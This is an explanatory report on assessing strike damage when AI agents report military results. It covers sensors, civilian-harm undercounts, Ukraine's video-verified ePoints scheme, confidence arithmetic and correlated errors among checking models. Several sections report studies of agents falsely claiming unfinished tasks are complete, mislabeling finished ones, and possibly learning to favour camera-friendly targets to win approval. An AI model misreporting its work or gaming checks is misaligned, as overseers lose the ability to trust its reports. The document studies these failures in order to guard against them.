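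When the instructions urged the agents not to give up, 57.9 percent of reports by Gemma 3 12B and 80.9 percent by Qwen3 8B were unfaithful. When the instructions asked them to state their limitations instead, the figures fell to 37.7 and 33.1 percent. Many of the tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't represent everyday use, and larger models may behave differently. But orders that stress completing the mission no matter what could plausibly make unfaithful reports more common too, and asking agents to state their limitations still left about a third of the reports unfaithful.

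Agents may make more false completion reports when part of the work is handed to another system. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) compared agents' reports of what stage a task had reached with the actual state of the software. In one scripted test of nine models, agents reported an unfinished task as complete 6.2 percent of the time. When the researchers removed a tool needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4 percent, although the step was still undone.

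The two changes were made together, so the main comparison cannot show which mattered more. One possible explanation is that the agents took "complete" to mean that they had nothing left to do. An agent that passes a launch order to a rocket battery may likewise have nothing left to do before the launch happens, so its report should state what stage the whole mission has reached, such as "order acknowledged, launch not confirmed".

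Agents also sometimes report a finished task as unfinished. Wang and colleagues asked agents in customer-service tasks to end each message with a label for the current stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right at least 74 percent of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48 to 64 percent once it was finished. When they mislabeled a finished task, they always chose an earlier stage. In the valley, such a report could delay the helicopters or lead to a second salvo against a radar that no longer works.

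GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its labels in a format that the researchers' software rejected, so the model initially scored zero at every stage. The researchers had to remove the wrapping to find out what the model had reported. A log that accepts only one format could likewise lose a correct report, and a headquarters needs to be able to tell a missing report from a report of failure.

GPT-6 Astra was too cautious about reporting completion in customer service, but it claimed completion in 70.9 percent of its failed robot runs. A model's good record on one type of work is weak evidence that its reports will be reliable on another, even if the model stays the same.

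### Finding the rates for military work

None of these four studies used military tasks, and nobody in them was trying to fool the agent. An enemy may put out decoys, jam a signal or switch off a working radar until the attack is over. A military agent might also have better sensors and stricter reporting rules than a shopping assistant, so its rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. The published rates are a reason to distrust an unsupported claim, but a staff cannot use them in the formula for its own missions without adjustment.

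The staff could measure its own rates in exercises where umpires know the true result. The exercises would have to include plenty of failures, such as lost orders, missed targets and damaged radars that keep transmitting, because the staff can't learn how an agent reports failure from a run of successes. The staff would also need to record how often the agent succeeds in each type of mission, and whether it reports those successes.

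If an agent admits all 20 of its failures in an exercise, its true rate of false success could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 admitted failures, that upper limit falls to about 5 percent. These limits hold only for the model and the kind of mission in the exercise. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the staff need to run the test again, because Advani found rates of false success from 13 to 79 percent among models doing the same customer-service work.

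## Choosing sensors and human observers

In an exercise, an umpire can tell the staff whether a radar still works after a strike, but in a real operation they have to find out from sensors and human observers, each of which provides only part of the answer. A camera can locate the craters, for example, while a listening post can detect the radar's signals. Evidence also takes time to arrive. The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) warns planners that "instantaneous ground truth is impossible".

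The best source depends on the decision. For the crossing at 04:00, the staff can learn from a listening post within seconds whether the radar is silent. For the return flight, they also need to inspect the equipment more closely to judge whether it could still work.

### What each source detects and misses

Some missiles and guided bombs carry a camera that sends video until impact. The video is good evidence of where the weapon went, and often of what it hit, but it doesn't show the damage. A cockpit camera can record the explosion, although smoke often hides the target and the aircraft soon leaves. Many satellite-guided bombs have no camera at all, and the crews that drop them may be too far away to see them land. The Air Force guide described this gap in 1998 and suggested a new check of whether the bomb hit its aimpoint, whether it exploded with full force and whether its fuze worked.

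A drone can watch a target before, during and after a strike, which makes its video more useful than a few seconds of footage from a passing jet. But its camera records only light or heat from surfaces in view. Roofs, trees and low cloud block that view, and a camera zoomed in on a radar does not record the road behind it.

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Their images can show a hole in a roof or an empty parking place, but only as they were when the satellite passed. Even better cameras cannot photograph what is hidden from above. *Combat Assessment*, a history by US Air Force officer Sopko, reports that jungle canopy and underground bunkers in Vietnam left many estimates of enemy losses at "unknown".

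A radar satellite sends out microwaves and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare two images taken from the same angle to find changes such as fresh vehicle tracks or a collapsed roof. Radar images are harder to interpret than photographs because a wrecked truck and a working one can give similar echoes. A steep hillside can also block the radar's view of a valley floor.

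Infrared sensors detect heat from sources such as explosions, fires and generator exhaust. They work in darkness, but thick cloud blocks them. A flash shows when and where something exploded, but not what it was. Heat detected later is also ambiguous, since a vehicle may be warm because its engine is running or because it is on fire.

Radio receivers can detect signals from a radar, a mobile phone or a command post. These signals are often the most direct evidence of whether equipment works, and intercepted conversations may include the enemy's report of its own damage. Encryption can hide the content of a message but not necessarily the transmitter's location or the amount of traffic. Receivers pick up nothing from a landline, and a silent transmitter may be broken or switched off.

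People on the ground can see under netting, hear an engine and answer questions. Forward observers and patrols work for the force that sent them. Intelligence services also recruit human agents, often people with access to places that soldiers cannot reach. Residents may know that a factory has sent its workers home, even if they have never been inside. All of them can misunderstand what they see, and recruited agents and residents may have reasons to slant their accounts.

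Open sources include news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. They can reveal effects far from the target, such as a power cut, but people tend to post what is dramatic and easy to film. Governments also manipulate the news. After Argentine aircraft attacked British ships at Bluff Cove in the 1982 Falklands War, British officials misled the press into reporting 400 to 900 killed and wounded, far above the true number. According to the online encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment*, the false figures may have contributed to weak Argentine resistance to the later assault on Port Stanley.

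The times in the table below are rough, and they assume that the staff arranged access to the source beforehand.

| Source | How soon it can arrive | How an enemy can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon and cockpit video | Live with a data link, otherwise after landing | Put out a decoy that looks real from the air |
| Drone video | Live, if a drone is nearby | Light a fire beside an intact vehicle, or jam the video link |
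| Optical satellite images | Hours, or days under cloud | Paint false damage, or move equipment between passes |
| Radar satellite images | Hours, by day or night | Set up metal reflectors that imitate vehicles |
| Infrared detection | Seconds for a flash, if a sensor is already watching | Use heaters as decoys and insulating covers on real equipment |
| Intercepted communications | Seconds to detect a signal, longer to decode and translate it | Stay silent or send false messages |
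| Ground observers | Minutes if in place, hours or days if a patrol has to walk in | Stage activity where observers are likely to be watching |
| Agents and residents | Hours to weeks | Plant rumours or threaten the source |
| Open sources | Minutes to days | Post old footage or issue false statements |

A defender may want damage to look worse than it is, so that the attacker leaves the target alone. Sopko reproduces a reconnaissance photograph of Schweinfurt, a German industrial city that US bombers raided in 1943. Arrows on the photograph mark camouflage meant to confuse damage assessors. A defender might also hide real damage, so that the attacker wastes another raid on a factory that has already stopped work.

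Speed also depends on the organisation that handles the evidence. During the Korean War, analysts phoned in preliminary assessments while the photographs were still wet from developing. But the Air Force took the pictures and the Army managed their interpretation, and this arrangement was often so slow that the front line had moved before the results arrived.

### How one detection directs the next

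Cross-cueing means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor or observer to the same place. It lets a staff find something with a wide-area sensor and then examine it with a narrower one. In the valley, the staff might use it to decide whether the helicopters can return by the same route at 06:30.

1. **03:42, infrared flash.** A sensor on a patrolling aircraft detects several flashes and gives a position accurate to about 200 metres. The time fits the rocket launch at 03:41, and the position fits the target.
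2. **03:50, drone.** The staff send the drone's crew the position, its margin of error and a picture of the radar from the day before. Through a gap in the cloud, the camera shows the antenna vehicle beside a burning truck. Then the gap closes.
3. **05:05, radar satellite.** The satellite images the whole valley through the cloud, and the drone's report tells analysts where to look first. By 05:40 they can see that the antenna, which was upright the day before, is lying flat. The explosion may have knocked it down, or the crew may have folded it to drive away.
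4. **06:10, ground observer.** A reconnaissance team on the opposite ridge receives one question: is the antenna broken or folded? Through a telescope, the team sees that the mast has snapped, and that soldiers are unloading a spare from a lorry.

Each step narrows what the next one has to check. The observer's answer also changes the decision, because the radar is out of action but may be working again soon. The staff might bring the return flight forward, choose another route or keep the listening post on watch until the helicopters return.

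The margin of error matters because the search area grows with its square. A position accurate to 200 metres leaves a circle of about 0.13 square kilometres to search. If the error is one kilometre, the circle covers 3.1 square kilometres, or 25 times as much, and the drone may run out of time before it finds the radar.

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a press account, describes the use of DELTA, a Ukrainian military system that combines battlefield information on a shared digital map. A duty officer entered the coordinates of a Russian soldier, and a marker appeared on the map for nearby units. Three attack drones took off within minutes. When the first one missed, the officer sent the strike location and the video to drone teams from two other units. The video would have helped them recognise the right person, which they could not do from coordinates alone.

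### When the first detection is wrong

Suppose instead that one rocket falls short and hits a fuel lorry 700 metres from the radar. The infrared sensor detects the fire. Its position does not match the target's, but the radar is mobile, so the staff assume that it had moved. The later reports are also accurate, but they describe the lorry rather than the radar: the drone films a burning military vehicle, the satellite image shows scorched ground in the same spot, and the ground team confirms a wreck.

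The staff have lost the sensors' time, and the satellite may not pass again until the afternoon. The radar crew have also had two hours to move. The staff are now more confident than they were after the flash, because four sources seem to agree. These sources are not independent about the location, since the last three were all directed to the same mistaken position.

Better sensors later in the chain do not solve this. If the first position is right 80 percent of the time and nobody checks it, the later sensors will cover the right place at most 80 percent of the time, however sharp their images are. One safeguard is to keep a sensor on the target's original position. Another is to compare what the drone finds with a pre-strike picture of the target, which in this case would show a radar antenna and not a fuel lorry. An analyst could also examine the whole satellite image before learning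 where the drone went.

Suppose an AI agent gets one digit wrong when copying the radar's coordinates into the launch order, and later uses the same wrong coordinates to request a drone. The rockets miss the target, but the drone finds six fresh craters where the agent reported a strike, which seems to confirm the report. The request for the drone should therefore take its coordinates from the approved target file, not from the agent's order or report.

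Analysts do need some information from whoever carried out the strike. Sopko found that intelligence analysts in the 1991 Gulf War sometimes received timely images but did not know when the aircraft had attacked or where the bombs were supposed to land. An analyst who doesn't know the time of the strike cannot tell whether an image shows the target before or after it, and a crater in a large airfield could be a precise hit or a miss if the aimpoint is unknown. In the valley, the launcher's own record can supply the time.

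### What people on the ground add

A forward observer watches a target from a position on the ground and reports what happens, usually by radio. An observer who was there before the strike knows what normal looked like and may notice, without being told to look, that a generator has stopped or a guard has left. Staff can also ask the observer follow-up questions, such as whether the soldiers near the antenna are repairing it or stripping it for parts.

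A patrol can get close enough to look inside a building whose roof is intact, identify a decoy by touching it, or collect fragments that show which weapon exploded. A patrol that reaches the radar could quickly settle a question that might occupy a satellite analyst for hours. Special operations troops report what they found when they return, and the Air Force guide treats their accounts as part of combat assessment.

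Confirmation by ground forces may come far too late for the next decision. In the Second World War, Allied bombers attacked factories deep inside Germany, and ground forces could not check the results until they had captured the territory. According to Sopko, that delayed verification by weeks, months or even years. The later surveys were useful for judging the bombing campaign, but a commander in 1943 could not use them to decide whether to send the bombers back the next day.

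Human observers also make mistakes. Through a telescope at night, distance is hard to judge and trucks are hard to tell apart. Observers also tend to see what they expect. If two teams on opposite ridges report the same wreck, a clerk may count it twice. It helps if observers report what they saw, such as "mast broken near the base", along with the time, distance and direction of view, because staff cannot check a bare conclusion such as "radar destroyed".

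Memory and pressure can also distort reports. In Korea, aircrew without strike cameras reported damage from what Sopko calls "fleeting memories" of their missions. In Vietnam, senior leaders wanted to show progress, and many damage assessments were exaggerated. The same pressure could affect a patrol whose commander has already announced success. Asking the patrol to report before it hears anyone else's assessment would reduce that influence.

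Fixed sensors can replace some human observation. US forces in Vietnam hid sensors along roads to count passing trucks. The Air Force guide calls this costly but considers it a possible way to measure how well attacks on supply routes were working. It describes counting the trucks that crews reported destroyed as "probably the poorest method". A damaged truck may soon be back on the road, and an enemy with spare trucks may not need the ones it has lost. However, the road sensors could not distinguish a truck full of ammunition from an empty one.

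The danger to human observers can outweigh the value of what they find. Enemy soldiers near the target may be searching for them, unexploded munitions may lie on the ground, and a radio call can give away a team's position. A second strike could hit the team checking the first. If a team gets into trouble, the commander may have to risk more people to rescue it.

The staff should ask what the commander would do with each possible answer. If helicopters will take another route whatever a patrol finds, there is little reason to send the patrol. If a team is already in position, asking it to look is much easier to justify. An AI agent that plans sensor use should not direct human observers as it would a camera, and a person should approve any request that would move them closer to the target.

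Human agents and residents may face greater risks, because they often have no unit nearby to protect them. Occupying troops might treat a shopkeeper who photographs a damaged bridge as a spy. Messages can also take days to arrive, and the bridge may have reopened by then. Paying for news of successful strikes gives sources a reason to invent successes, so it is safer to pay for reliable information whatever it shows.

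### Civilian harm that cameras miss

A source good enough to confirm damage to a target may still miss the people who died beside it. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that the US Defense Department's assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm. Their study, which the US research organisation CNA carried out for the department, draws on more than 2,000 real cases of civilian harm from two decades.

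An assessment made from the air would err in that direction for several reasons. People inside a building are out of view before the strike and may be under rubble after it. Neighbours may carry away the wounded and bury the dead before the next satellite passes. A death in hospital a week later will not appear in the video. The camera operator is following the target, so a family on the next street may never appear on camera.

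Assumptions can make this worse. Those listed by Lewis and colleagues include that no civilians are present and that the department will know about any harm that occurs. A crew that sees no civilians may report that there were none, and an analyst watching the same video may agree. The record then shows a strike without civilian harm, which makes the method look reliable. The team also found that someone often knew a detail that would have stopped the attack if it had reached the right people. For instance, a patrol might have seen farm workers sleeping in a barn without anyone telling the battery.

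Investigators on the ground can interview survivors, visit hospitals, check burial records and match fragments to a weapon. They may learn how many people lived in a house that looked empty from above. But their findings can be wrong, especially if an armed group controls whom they meet or if months have passed. Video can help test a witness's account of the time and place, and the witness can explain what the video does not show.

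Assessments usually undercount civilian harm, and to estimate by how much, a staff needs to compare air-based assessments with ground investigations of the same strikes. Suppose that analysts using video find no civilian harm in 200 strikes, and investigators then visit 40 of the sites, chosen at random, and find harm at six. That is 15 percent, which suggests that about 30 of the 200 strikes harmed civilians, although with so few visits the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 30 percent. Visiting only the sites where someone complained would not give a fair estimate, because some places have no survivors or no safe way to complain.

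Investigating every strike would not be feasible in a large war. Lewis and colleagues recommend that the department develop ways to assess civilian harm across a whole operation, using new methods and data. Investigators could help check these estimates with random visits where they can get access. An AI agent that has only drone video should write, for example, "none seen in four minutes of video, no ground visit" rather than "civilian casualties: none", so that later readers know how little anyone had checked.

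### Ukraine's rule that hits need video

Ukraine requires video evidence before rewarding drone units, and it applies this rule to a very large number of claims. Under the ePoints programme, units upload recordings of their hits and receive points, which they can spend on drones and other equipment.

Someone outside the unit checks each claim. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (2026) states that DELTA holds a video of every drone hit and that Brave1, a government cluster for defence technology, verifies it. The same ministry's earlier announcement, *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026), names the Innovation Development Fund of the Ministry of Digital Transformation as the checker. Reporters for the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* met some of the analysts in an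 office block in Kyiv. Although the checkers are outside the unit, they are still part of the programme, because Brave1 also runs the market where units spend their points.

The programme counts drone strikes on soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters, as well as enemy drones shot down. Analysts classify results as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. One analyst told the BBC that artillery is the hardest target to judge because Russian crews are good at hiding and digging in.

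Video from an attacking drone, like video from a missile, often cuts out when the weapon explodes. It may show a tank filling the frame but not whether the tank still works after the strike. A second drone can record the aftermath, so the number of cameras matters as well as the rule requiring a camera. A separate checker helps catch careless or dishonest claims, but a checker with only the unit's own clip still relies on a single source.

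Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to President of Ukraine (2026), the presidential office's account of an awards ceremony. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) reports that the monthly total of confirmed results rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. June's total averages one result every 13 seconds. If each took five minutes to check, the work would occupy about 70 analysts on eight-hour shifts every day, not counting second checks of doubtful cases. DELTA has software that automatically detects objects in video.

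The ministry reported over 41,000 verified hits on Russian soldiers in October 2026, including almost 24,000 killed, according to the Ukrainian news report *Рекордні втрати РФ* ("Record Russian losses"; bigmir)net, 2026). The ministry's broader estimate of Russian losses that month was 54,400. Artillery and mines also kill and wound soldiers, often off camera, so the difference does not mean that a quarter of the losses were invented. Video does not make the smaller number exact either, because a soldier lying still may be dead, unconscious or pretending.

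The October figures also suggest that checking takes time. On 3 November, the ministry put drone hits on soldiers at 27,829 for the first 25 days of October. The later total would leave more than 13,000 hits for the last six days, and the reported growth in drone hits suggests that drones made nearly all of them. But according to the ministry's daily figures, total Russian losses in those six days were at most 12,250. The most likely explanation is that analysts were still approving earlier videos, although the two counts may also differ in what they include. A commander who treated the first figure as final would have underestimated the drone units' results.

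All these numbers come from a government at war, which has reasons to publish high ones. The video requirement makes them more credible than a count based only on unit reports, but outsiders would need access to the recordings to test the numbers. With access, they could draw a random sample, look for duplicates and see how often two analysts gave the same verdict.

Since the start of 2026, units have used their points to order equipment costing 14 billion hryvnias, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026). This gives crews a strong reason to record and upload their results. The government can also direct crews' attention by changing point values. The BBC reported that the value of killing a soldier rose from two points to six as Russia made more use of small groups on foot or motorbikes, and that capturing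 a soldier was worth ten times as much as killing one. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, lists 12 points for a casualty, 20 for an immobilised tank and 40 for a destroyed one.

These rewards can distort behaviour even when every video is genuine. Dymytro, a soldier, complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. Striking an immobilised tank again may be sensible if the enemy could tow it away and repair it, but it may also waste a drone that could have protected troops elsewhere. The video would look the same in both cases, so the checker also needs to know what the unit knew about the tank and what else it could have attacked.

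The rule also favours results that a camera can record. A drone unit that forces a supply convoy to turn back may have achieved more than one that destroys an empty truck, but it has less to upload. UNITED24 Media reported plans to extend the points in 2026 to air defence units, army aviation and snipers, whose results may need other kinds of evidence. Training an AI agent to earn approval from video checks is likely to create a similar bias. The agent could learn to prefer targets that burn visibly, even when the commander needs a radar to stay silent for 20 minutes.

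## Combining sources and stating confidence

Suppose an agent reports that it has destroyed a radar, and a drone's camera then shows a damaged antenna. The staff have to combine the two reports and state how sure they are, using one of the three doctrinal labels: CONFIRMED (at least 95 percent), PROBABLE (50 to 94 percent) or POSSIBLE (below 50 percent).

The Joint Chiefs' instruction on combat assessment does not require a fixed number of sources for any label. CONFIRMED is a level of confidence, so one very good source can be enough even when four poor ones may not be. A first assessment often rests on a single source, such as video from the weapon, because nothing else has arrived yet.

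The labels are coarse. PROBABLE covers both a 50 percent chance and a chance of about 94 percent. If a staff labeled 2,000 strikes CONFIRMED, each with a probability of exactly 95 percent, about 100 of the labels would be wrong. It therefore helps to record the percentage and the sources beside the label.

### Updating by odds

An agent's claim of success on an easier mission might be true 84 percent of the time, or odds of 5.25 to 1. This estimate combines an assumed success rate with the rate of false success that Advani measured.

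A sensor then checks the target. It detects real damage 80 percent of the time and wrongly reports damage 10 percent of the time, so a report of damage is eight times as likely if the damage is real. The staff multiply the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the damage is real ÷ chance of this report if it is not)

5.25 × (0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 42

Odds of 42 to 1 equal a probability of about 98 percent, which is enough for CONFIRMED. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 claims, the sensor would report damage for about 67 of the 84 true ones and between one and two of the 16 false ones.

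The calculation assumes that the sensor is independent of the agent, so that its chance of wrongly reporting damage stays at 10 percent even when the agent is wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the second report merely repeats the first, perhaps because an analyst copied the log entry. A copy always reports damage. If the damage is real, the chance of a second report of damage is now 90 percent, halfway between 100 and 80. If it is not real, the chance is 55 percent, halfway between 100 and 10. The ratio of these chances falls from 8 to about 1.6, and the staff can be only 90 percent confident that the damage is real.

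| Chance that the second report merely repeats the first | Confidence after both report damage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | CONFIRMED |
| 25% | 93% | PROBABLE |
| 50% | 90% | PROBABLE |
| 100% | 84% | PROBABLE |

In this example, the result falls below 95 percent if the chance of copying is above about one in seven. Staff can rarely measure that chance, but they can often find out where a report came from.

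Confidence also depends on how likely the agent's claim is to be true before any sensor checks it. On harder missions, where that likelihood might be only 34 percent, the same sensor would raise confidence to roughly 80 percent, and a second independent sensor of the same quality would raise it to 97 percent. A rule that always accepts the agent's report once one sensor confirms it would therefore be strict enough for some missions but too lax for harder ones.

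### How sources come to share an error

Circular reporting occurs when a report returns to a headquarters by another route and looks like new information. For example, an agent's "strike complete" entry might go into a brigade's daily summary. An allied headquarters reads the summary and includes the strike in its own intelligence report, which then comes back to the brigade as allied confirmation. The staff now have three documents, but the only evidence behind them is the software's acknowledgement of a launch order.

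Missile warning systems also have to avoid counting the same event twice. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which may have been replaced since. Warning messages travel by a fast route and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy when it arrives. The instruction also requires operators to cancel one of the messages if they have reported a single missile under two track numbers. Duplicate strike reports are harder to spot because each office may reword them. Each report should therefore name the original observer and give the time of the observation, so that staff can count observations rather than documents.

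An error in a shared database can mislead the staff even when every sensor works perfectly. Suppose the target file lists the wrong building as an enemy command post. The rockets hit that building, and a drone and a satellite both show it in ruins. Both damage reports are correct, but the real command post is still working across the street. Another image of the ruins would not reveal the error. The staff would need evidence that does not depend on the file, such as the location of the command post's radio signals.

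Two analysts who watch the same video are partly independent. One may notice something the other carelessly missed, but if smoke hides the antenna, neither can see it. The staff should treat their agreement as one observation that a second person has checked.

An enemy can also deliberately make sensors agree on something false. An inflatable radar with a heater and a small transmitter could fool a camera, an infrared sensor and a radio receiver at once. After a strike, the crew of a real radar might fold the antenna, light a fire beside it and stop transmitting to make it look destroyed. Sensors that make unrelated errors in peacetime may then make the same error, because the enemy has studied what each one detects.

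Using the same AI model to write the report and check it adds another source of shared error. The model can easily make the same wrong assumption in both sessions, even if the second session has no record of the first.

### When language models make the same mistakes

A headquarters could use a different company's model to check the agent's report. That would help only if the two models tend to fail on different cases. Most of the research on this uses questions with known answers, not military reports, and it gives little support for relying on a different supplier.

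*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A better checking model will therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but the agent that wrote the report is more likely to share the mistakes that remain.

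The overlap can be larger in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

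Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

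effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for independent judges with the same accuracy.

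Some of these errors may be due to ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on sentences where at least 80 percent of people agreed. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Newer models also share failures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 percent. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. Still, a staff that tests its checking models two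 at a time could underestimate how often the whole panel will miss an error.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and *r* is again the correlation between their errors. Suppose each checker accepts 30 percent of false strike reports. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 17 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 14 percent, while halving each checker's error rate instead lowers it to 7 percent.

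Those two correlations come from the paper's own experiments with 15 open models. Detectors that read the models' internal activations had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Yet the share of false claims that both detectors accepted fell only from 9.8 percent for same-family pairs to 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another type of detector, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. When the researchers used the models' text answers instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share depends partly on how many false claims the models receive, so it does not predict the rate for strike reports.

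Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that does not require knowing the truth. Staff could ask each model separately whether "the radar is transmitting" and "the radar is not transmitting" are true. A model that labels both statements true must be wrong about one, and if two models do this, they share an error. But the check cannot detect an error when a model labels the false statement true and the true one false, and a well-trained model may make most of its errors that way.

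### Getting a useful check from the same model

Models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers in a fresh session. The checkers accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong answers. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient the checkers were and how easy the errors were to miss.

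Even when the models could not see their first wrong answer, they reached the same or a compatible wrong answer on the second attempt in 79.0 percent of cases. A headquarters could have the same problem if it gave the model the same photograph again and asked whether the radar was destroyed.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model name a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A fresh session then described that detail without seeing either answer, and they used the description to choose which answer to keep. This method accepted wrong answers less often, by 14.6 percentage points, than the best method that only hid the original answer. For the radar, the question might be whether the mast is upright, folded or snapped, and the session answering it should not be told that anyone has reported a strike.

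Checking a report against new evidence can help more than getting a new opinion on it. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own output if, in the checking session, it looks up a source or repeats a calculation to test a particular claim. The robot tests described earlier fit this argument, because GPT-6 Astra recognised most of its own false claims when it examined the final camera images.

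An agent's self-check is more informative when it finds a problem than when it finds none. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their finished work more than 99 percent of the time. When a check indicated an error, it was right in about 93 percent of cases, but the checks missed many errors. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. A staff should therefore act on an agent's warning of an error, but should not count "I checked and found no errors" as a second source.

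Choosing a different model can still be worthwhile. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong reasoning models gained most from checkers in other model families, and that a checker was more likely to accept wrong answers from a model whose answers resembled its own. Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit, perhaps because their tasks and methods were different. Before choosing a pair, a headquarters could give both models old strike reports with known outcomes and count how many false ones both accept, instead of assuming that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

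### Two physical methods in missile warning

Missile warning has a stricter standard for independence between sources. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. The main sources are infrared satellites and radar. The military calls this requirement "dual phenomenology", meaning that the two sources detect different physical effects of the same event.

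The satellites detect heat from the rocket's engines soon after launch. Radars later detect the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a hot exhaust plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no missile track on a radar, and a radar fault produces no heat for the satellites to detect.

A Soviet false alarm shows the value of checking one kind of sensor against another. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to judge the report before ground radars could check it. He decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably involve far more missiles. The radars then detected nothing when the missiles should have come into view. Investigators later blamed the satellite warning on sunlight reflecting off high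 clouds.

Two sensors of the same type give less protection than two of different types, but they can still help. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) suggests that eliminating false alarms may be an even more important reason for a second satellite than tracking missiles in three dimensions. A reflection that is bright from one angle may be invisible from another. But a fault in shared software could affect both satellites. Hayes raises a similar concern about the US systems for regional and strategic warning, which share satellites and ground stations.

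The 2011 instruction also has a safeguard that could be mistaken for a second source. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning site has to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental releases, but it doesn't stop an operator who believes a false alarm from reporting it. Requiring an AI agent to answer "are you sure?" before it submits a completion report provides the same limited protection.

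For confirming a strike on a radar, a camera and a radio receiver are the closest equivalent to the missile-warning pair. Two drones with similar cameras are more like two satellites. The second drone helps if a tree blocks the first one's view, but a convincing decoy may fool both.

### The red team

Software and sensors cannot supply every possible explanation for a set of reports. To help find others, US joint doctrine gives commanders a red team, a group of trained people who independently examine alternatives to the staff's view, including how the situation looks to the enemy. The team mainly questions assumptions, unlike red teams in computer security, which usually attack a system to find its weaknesses. It advises the commander but does not make the decision.

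For a damage assessment, the red team could first trace each report to its original observation, then ask how a competent enemy might have produced the same evidence with the radar still intact. If the drone footage shows smoke and a flat antenna, the crew may have folded the antenna and burned some tyres. The red team should also propose an observation that would distinguish real damage from deception, such as a closer view of the hinge at the base of the mast.

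If a red team raises doubts but finds no shared source and no practical way to fake the damage, the staff should not lower its estimate. If the team discovers that the "allied report" came from the agent's own log entry, the staff should remove that report from the calculation, which could lower the label from CONFIRMED to PROBABLE.

The red team should include no one who wrote the assessment, and it needs access to the raw reports. When the next decision is ten minutes away, one officer with a short list of questions may have to serve as the red team. An AI model could suggest alternative explanations, but if the same model drafted the assessment, it may overlook the same possibilities again.

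### When one sensor disagrees

If every source must agree, one broken camera could block a true report, and an enemy would need to deceive only one sensor to make the staff doubt a successful strike. This problem gets worse as the number of sensors grows. The table shows what would happen with independent sensors that each detect real damage 80 percent of the time and wrongly report damage 10 percent of the time.

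| Rule for accepting a report | True reports accepted | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports damage | 96% | 19% |
| Both of two sensors report damage | 64% | 1% |
| At least two of three report damage | 90% | 3% |
| All three report damage | 51% | 0.1% |

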